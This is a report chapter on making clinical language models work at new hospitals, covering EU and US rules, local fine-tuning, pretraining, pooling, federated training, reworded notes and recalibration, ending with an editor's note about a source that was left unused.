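The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring data that suit the place of use. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained a triage model on notes from a city teaching hospital would therefore need to consider whether those notes suit a rural emergency department that will use the model. The Act sets no minimum number of hospitals and does not require a test at each one.

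These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, explains that a 2026 amendment gave stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as many medical devices, has until August 2028. The amendment did not change the data requirements for stand-alone systems. Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time.

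US rules have focused on disclosure. A 2024 federal rule requires developers of certified record systems to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including how relevant the training data are to the intended setting and how the tool performed on data from other sources. The rule does not require anyone to run a test, because a developer with no external results can say so. It also does not cover tools that a hospital buys separately from another company. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation, so hospitals should check whether they still apply and ask for the same information in their contracts.

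The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only some of this software. A 2016 law excludes administrative tools, such as those for billing, and some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can check the basis for its advice themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance so that it regulates less decision-support software. Under principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, the data for AI that counts as a medical device should represent the intended patients. The principles are not binding, and a developer can meet them by including a good mix of ages and ethnic groups, even if the notes come from very few hospitals.

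Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should describe where their data came from, including the number and location of the centres, and identify differences between the development and test data. A companion checklist from 2025, TRIPOD-LLM, covers large language models. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* lists related tools, including PROBAST+AI for judging a study's risk of bias and DECIDE-AI for the first evaluations of a system in clinical use.

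These checklists make a narrow test easier to spot, but they do not forbid one. A study whose notes all came from one teaching hospital can still follow TRIPOD+AI in full, as long as it reports this clearly.

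## Ways to make models hold up across hospitals

If a model does badly in a hospital's own test, the hospital can train it further, look for one trained on more hospitals, or correct its output. Some models need no changes. Lee and colleagues, for example, moved their heart surgery model to two satellite hospitals without retraining it and found no significant loss in performance.

### Fine-tuning on local notes

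To fine-tune a model locally, a hospital needs its own labelled notes and has to keep some of them out of training to check whether the new version is better.

NYU Langone tested this with NYUTron, the pretrained model on which ClinicLLM is based. In Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A*, Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, says the team built one version with data from the whole health system, one with data from Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and one with data from NYU's hospital in Brooklyn. They tested the system-wide version at both hospitals, then swapped the two single-hospital versions. Both did worse after the swap, and fine-tuning on notes from the new hospital made up for the loss "to a certain extent".

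The cause of the drop is unclear. Oermann told Healthcare Innovation that the two hospitals have very different physicians, but in an article by NYU Langone Health he attributes the drop to different patients. Using one hospital's model at the other changes both the physicians and the patients at once. Note length may also contribute, since Brooklyn's notes are longer on average and the model reads only the start of each one. Both hospitals belong to one urban health system, so moving a model to a rural hospital could cause a larger drop.

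Oermann told NVIDIA that hospitals without the resources to train a model from scratch could fine-tune one on "a small sample of local data" using rented processors, and that this is "within reach of almost everyone in healthcare". NVIDIA sells those processors, and its staff worked on NYUTron. A small hospital would probably find it easier to get computing power than enough notes. ClinicLLM ranked patients poorly at Hospital 4 even after local fine-tuning on 3,451 notes. A rural hospital with 350 stays a year would need about ten years to collect that many admission notes.

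Extracting facts can take far fewer examples. In Florida, 233 local notes were enough to train a good de-identification model. But someone has to label notes for such a task by hand, whereas a hospital can get readmission labels from its own admission records. Those records miss patients who were readmitted elsewhere.

A hospital may be able to fine-tune one model for several tasks. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, a version of Lang1 fine-tuned on all five NYU tasks together scored within one percentage point of the single-task versions on each task. A small hospital could then maintain one model instead of five, but it would still have to test every task, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at something it did well before, as happened with names in Oxford.

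### Further pretraining on local notes

Further pretraining on a hospital's own notes needs no labels, and could teach a model local abbreviations and phrasing before fine-tuning.

In *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, Bear Don’t Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested whether the notes have to come from the hospital that will use the model. They took a small model pretrained on biomedical papers and trained three versions of it, each on about 255 million tokens of notes. The first version used intensive care notes from MIMIC, the second used intensive care notes from Columbia University's medical center in New York, and the third used Columbia notes of all kinds.

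The team fine-tuned every version for two tasks at each hospital: assigning the 50 most common diagnosis codes, and finding five facts about a patient's life, such as smoking and housing. Local knowledge could well help with both, because only 24 of the 50 codes were the same at the two hospitals, and a note may record homelessness just by naming a local shelter.

Yet the three versions performed about equally well. They outperformed the models without clinical pretraining in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. A hospital could therefore start with a model pretrained on another hospital's notes with little loss in performance.

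The study's evidence does not fully support its title. The Boston test of facts about patients' lives had only 56 notes, too few to detect a moderate difference, and both hospitals are large teaching centres. The result also applies only to pretraining, because Bear Don't Walk and colleagues fine-tuned each version on notes from the hospital where they tested it. They write that task-specific models probably still need local adaptation.

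Each round of pretraining took about two and a half days on one consumer graphics card. A small hospital would find it harder to collect enough text than to run the training. Columbia's general set contained 280,000 notes from 109,000 patients, and a critical access hospital would need many years to produce that many notes.

Later studies have mostly found small gains from further pretraining. In *Identifying Risk Factors Associated With Lower Back Pain in Electronic Medical Record*, training a biomedical model on 57,000 relevant notes improved performance by about 2%, which was not significant. *Clinical entity-aware domain adaptation in low resource setting for inflammatory bowel disease* reports a rise in F1 score from 72.8% to 74.9% for Dutch text. That model was first trained on general Dutch text, so the gain may come from learning medical language rather than one hospital's writing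 habits.

Pretraining on clinical notes of some kind matters more when labels are scarce. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* compares three models fine-tuned on a small number of reports. The one pretrained on MIMIC-III had an F1 score of 0.87, while the one pretrained on biomedical papers and the one pretrained on general text scored between 0.26 and 0.52. However, *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP* describes contradictory findings on which mix of text is best for clinical tasks.

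The strongest case for a hospital pretraining its own model comes from NYU. Even with all of NYU's notes labelled for readmission, pretraining raised Lang1's AUC by 4.7 percentage points over a model that started with random parameters. With only 100 labelled notes, Lang1 was 17.9 points ahead of a model of the same size adapted to biomedical text. But neither comparison included a model pretrained on another hospital's notes, so these results don't contradict the 2021 study.

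Training the 1-billion-parameter version took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost roughly $180,000. Continuing to pretrain an existing open model costs less, but the gains level off sooner. For any fixed amount of training text, the NYU team got better results by using a larger share of it for fine-tuning. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore usually pay for labels before paying for pretraining.

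### Pooling notes from several hospitals

Adding another hospital's notes gives a model more examples, including wording and illnesses that are rare in the original notes. It can also teach the model relationships that don't hold at the original hospital.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how often patients described as living alone are readmitted. The true rate is 20% at this hospital and 26% at a larger one, which can supply data on 980 such patients. The table compares the typical error (root mean square error) of an estimate based on local patients alone with one based on pooled data from both hospitals.

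| Local patients | Typical error, local only | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 4.1 points |

Pooling helps with 20 local patients because chance is the bigger problem. With 500, the local estimate is already quite precise, and adding the other hospital's patients makes it less accurate. Language models estimate many such relationships at once, so pooling can improve some predictions and worsen others.

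The same trade-off may explain why Llama-3.2-1B predicted Boston readmissions better after fine-tuning on New York's larger set of notes. Pooling can also create shortcuts, as with the word "Dispo" in the earlier example.

Choosing only similar notes from other hospitals can leave too little data. When Rahman and colleagues set a very strict similarity threshold, so few notes remained that none belonged to a patient who was readmitted.

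The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a US project that combines records from many institutions, provides a small test of pooling notes across sites for extraction. In *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2023) built software to find 20 symptoms of COVID-19 in notes from the Mayo Clinic and the universities of Minnesota and Kentucky. They compared hand-written rules with a fine-tuned clinical BERT model, making one version of each with Mayo notes alone and another with notes from all three sites. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column shows how well two people agreed when they labelled the notes.

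| Test notes | Rules, Mayo only | Rules, three sites | BERT, Mayo only | BERT, three sites | Agreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.686 |
| Minnesota | 0.754 | 0.806 | 0.567 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
| Kentucky | 0.697 | 0.769 | 0.442 | 0.492 | 0.373 |

Adding notes from more sites improved both the rule-based software and BERT in Minnesota and Kentucky without making either worse at Mayo. The gains are uncertain because Minnesota supplied only 36 notes and Kentucky 20, and the margins of error before and after the change overlap. At these two sites, the team also tested the improved rules partly on the notes it had used to improve them, which probably inflated the scores. BERT did much worse than the rules throughout, mainly because there were so few labelled notes.

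A nurse and a graduate student at Mayo labelled the notes from all the sites. They trained on Mayo notes because collecting de-identified notes from the other sites took four months, and they agreed much less often on notes from those sites. For shortness of breath, agreement was 0.70 at Mayo, 0.30 in Minnesota and 0.24 in Kentucky. Some of the software's apparent errors at the other sites may therefore be due to unreliable labels.

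Liu and colleagues conclude that each site should label its own notes and run its own tests, because local staff know why a note was written and how the record system stores it. The notes can then stay at the hospital, but a small hospital must find a clinician with time to learn the shared labelling rules.

### Federated training

Federated training lets hospitals build a shared model without pooling their notes. A coordinator, such as a university, runs many rounds of the same procedure:

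1. The coordinator sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy for a short time on its own labelled notes.
3. Each hospital sends back the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more notes, and applies them to the shared model.

Suppose one parameter in a federated model starts at 0.50. Training on a large hospital's 9,000 notes moves it to 0.60, and training on a small hospital's 1,000 notes moves it to 0.20. Weighting by number of notes gives an average of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56, so the shared parameter rises even though the small hospital's notes lowered it. Equal weights would give 0.40, but quirks in the 1,000 notes would then count as much as patterns in the 9,000. A small hospital that takes part in federated training may therefore get a model that doesn't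 suit it, and may still need to fine-tune the result.

A small hospital would need a secure computer with a suitable processor, labelled notes in the agreed format, and someone to maintain the software. A model with 109 million parameters takes up about 436 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Sending it to a hospital and back in each of 100 training rounds would transfer about 87 gigabytes, which is manageable. A model with 70 billion parameters would require about 640 times as much data transfer, unless the hospitals trained only a small part of it.

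The N3C results are only indirect evidence for this method, because the team pooled all the notes at Mayo. They suggest what a model could gain from several sites' notes, but not how much of that gain it would keep if hospitals exchanged only parameters. Differences in labelling would remain, and could be harder to spot because no one could read all the notes side by side.

Federated training still carries a privacy risk, even though the notes stay at each hospital. Like finished models, the model updates that hospitals send can be open to membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was used in training. Someone who obtains the updates may also recover some of the text. Several N3C institutions thought a trained model's parameters might leak personal information. Liu and colleagues expect federated training to need much more institutional review than sharing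 hand-written rules, which people can read and check for names.

Hospitals can reduce the risk by encrypting their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, or by adding random noise to the updates, though too much noise makes the model less accurate. Hospitals can also replace identifiers with surrogates before training. Vakili and colleagues found that this did not measurably harm their Swedish models' performance on clinical tasks.

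### Synthetic and reworded notes

Another option is to use a language model to write new notes or reword existing ones, then train on the results. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) evaluates the reworded MIMIC notes in *MIMIC-Ext-SynNotes*. The team made these by running 4.6 million notes through three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. This turned 1.4 billion words into 9.1 billion and took about 1,800 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $7,000 at the rate NYU paid for similar processors.

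The team then trained models on either the original or the reworded notes and tested each on notes of the same kind. On three tasks, including predicting death in hospital and readmission, models trained on reworded notes did about as well as those trained on the originals. When assigning detailed diagnosis codes, their F1 scores were 4 to 10% lower. Rewording had removed many details, especially from long notes. When Llama reworded notes of more than 2,000 words, only 31% of the original facts remained.

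Rewording long notes in pieces of about 150 words raised that share to 79%. But the proportion of statements supported by the original note fell from 90% to 87%, because the model often lacked the context to interpret a passage correctly. Some models mistook blood pressure for breathing rate or invented names and dates where de-identification had left blanks. A hospital would need clinicians to check a sample of the output before training on it.

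Reworded notes were most useful when added to real ones. They helped models learn rare diagnosis codes, which had few examples in the original notes. But all the notes came from MIMIC, so the study doesn't show whether adding reworded notes helps a model at another hospital.

Rewording a note changes its language but not the patient, the tests ordered, the treatments available or the outcome. If 20 of 1,000 notes describe farm injuries, adding two reworded copies of each note gives 3,000 notes, of which 60, still 2%, describe farm injuries in the same 20 people. A developer could raise that share by rewording the farm injury notes more often, but could not learn from them how a hospital without a surgeon treats such patients.

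A language model could write notes from scratch for a rural hospital. If it had learned from one city hospital's records, it would tend to reproduce that hospital's patients and routines. If a developer supplied the rural details in the instructions, the developer's knowledge of rural care would limit how realistic the notes were. Developers would still need real rural notes to check the generated ones.

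### Recalibration and standard wording

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks without retraining it. Suppose a model predicts 52 readmissions among a small hospital's 350 patients, but only 30 occur. The predicted odds are 52/298, or about 0.174, and the actual odds are 30/320, or about 0.094. Dividing the actual odds by the predicted odds gives a correction factor of 0.54.

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.54 gives 0.23, which is a risk of about 19%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% drops to about 6%. The factor of 0.54 is approximate, and statistical software can find the one that makes the total match exactly.

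The calculation takes minutes and needs only the predictions and the outcomes. But with only 30 readmissions, chance can noticeably affect the result. The hospital's long-run average could plausibly be 20 or 40 a year, which would make the first patient's corrected risk about 13% or 24%. A hospital should use several years of data if its practices have not changed much, and check the correction on later patients.

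Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot help a model that ranks them badly, such as ClinicLLM at Hospital 4. It works best when hospitals differ in overall risk but the same features make a patient riskier everywhere. The heart failure study in the previous section found roughly this pattern, though in coded data. If a model's high predictions are too high and its low predictions too low, the hospital also has to narrow the spread of the predictions, and estimating how much takes more data.

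Another simple fix is to make a new hospital's notes look more like the training notes. Staff can list local headings and abbreviations and have a program convert them, so that "HPI" becomes "History of Present Illness". This takes little computing, but it needs someone who knows the local notes. Abbreviations with several meanings need care. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

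Storing notes in a common format also helps. The N3C software reads notes from a standard database table, so each site can run it without writing a new program to find them. However, a common format doesn't standardize how doctors write the notes.

A language model could go further and reword every hospital's notes in one style before another model reads them. The MIMIC experiment gives some evidence that this is feasible, since models trained and tested on reworded notes did as well as usual on three tasks. But it used only one hospital's notes, so it did not test whether a common style helps a model work at other hospitals. The newer self-harm system in Victoria adds a language model's written evidence to each triage note. Its success at Latrobe is more encouraging, although the system's other changes may explain part of it.

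### Comparing the methods

The table compares what each method would ask of a small hospital that is adopting someone else's model.

| Method | Local data | Local skill | Evidence that it helps at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Predictions and outcomes, ideally for 100 or more cases | Basic statistics | Sound in principle; little direct testing on note-based models |
| Standard headings and wording | A sample of notes | Knowledge of local notes, some programming | Promising, but hard to separate from other changes |
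| Local fine-tuning | Hundreds of labelled notes for simple extraction, often thousands for prediction | Machine learning and labelling | Strongest, though gains vary and most tests are at large hospitals |
| Further local pretraining | Very many unlabelled notes | Machine learning | Small or no gain over pretraining on other clinical notes |
| Pooling | Labelled notes that the hospital can share | Labelling and de-identification | Mixed |
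| Federated training | Labelled notes that stay on site | Labelling, security and system maintenance | Indirect, from pooled notes |
| Reworded notes | None if the developer does the work | Clinical checking | Helps with rare codes in MIMIC; untested at a new hospital |

For a hospital with a few hundred stays a year, it makes sense to start by recalibrating the model if it ranks patients well, and by fixing how it handles headings and abbreviations if it misses facts clearly stated in the notes. Fine-tuning is worth the effort when these repairs fail and the hospital or its health system can label enough notes to train and retest the model.

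<!-- Note to the editor: the researcher reported that the tool refused the NYUTron journal article (S3) as "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere. I took that to cover the PMC copy too and did not use it. The Manhattan–Brooklyn experiment is told from the interviews instead, so it lacks the AUCs and the gain by number of local examples that you asked for. If you confirm that the article may be used, those can be added. -->
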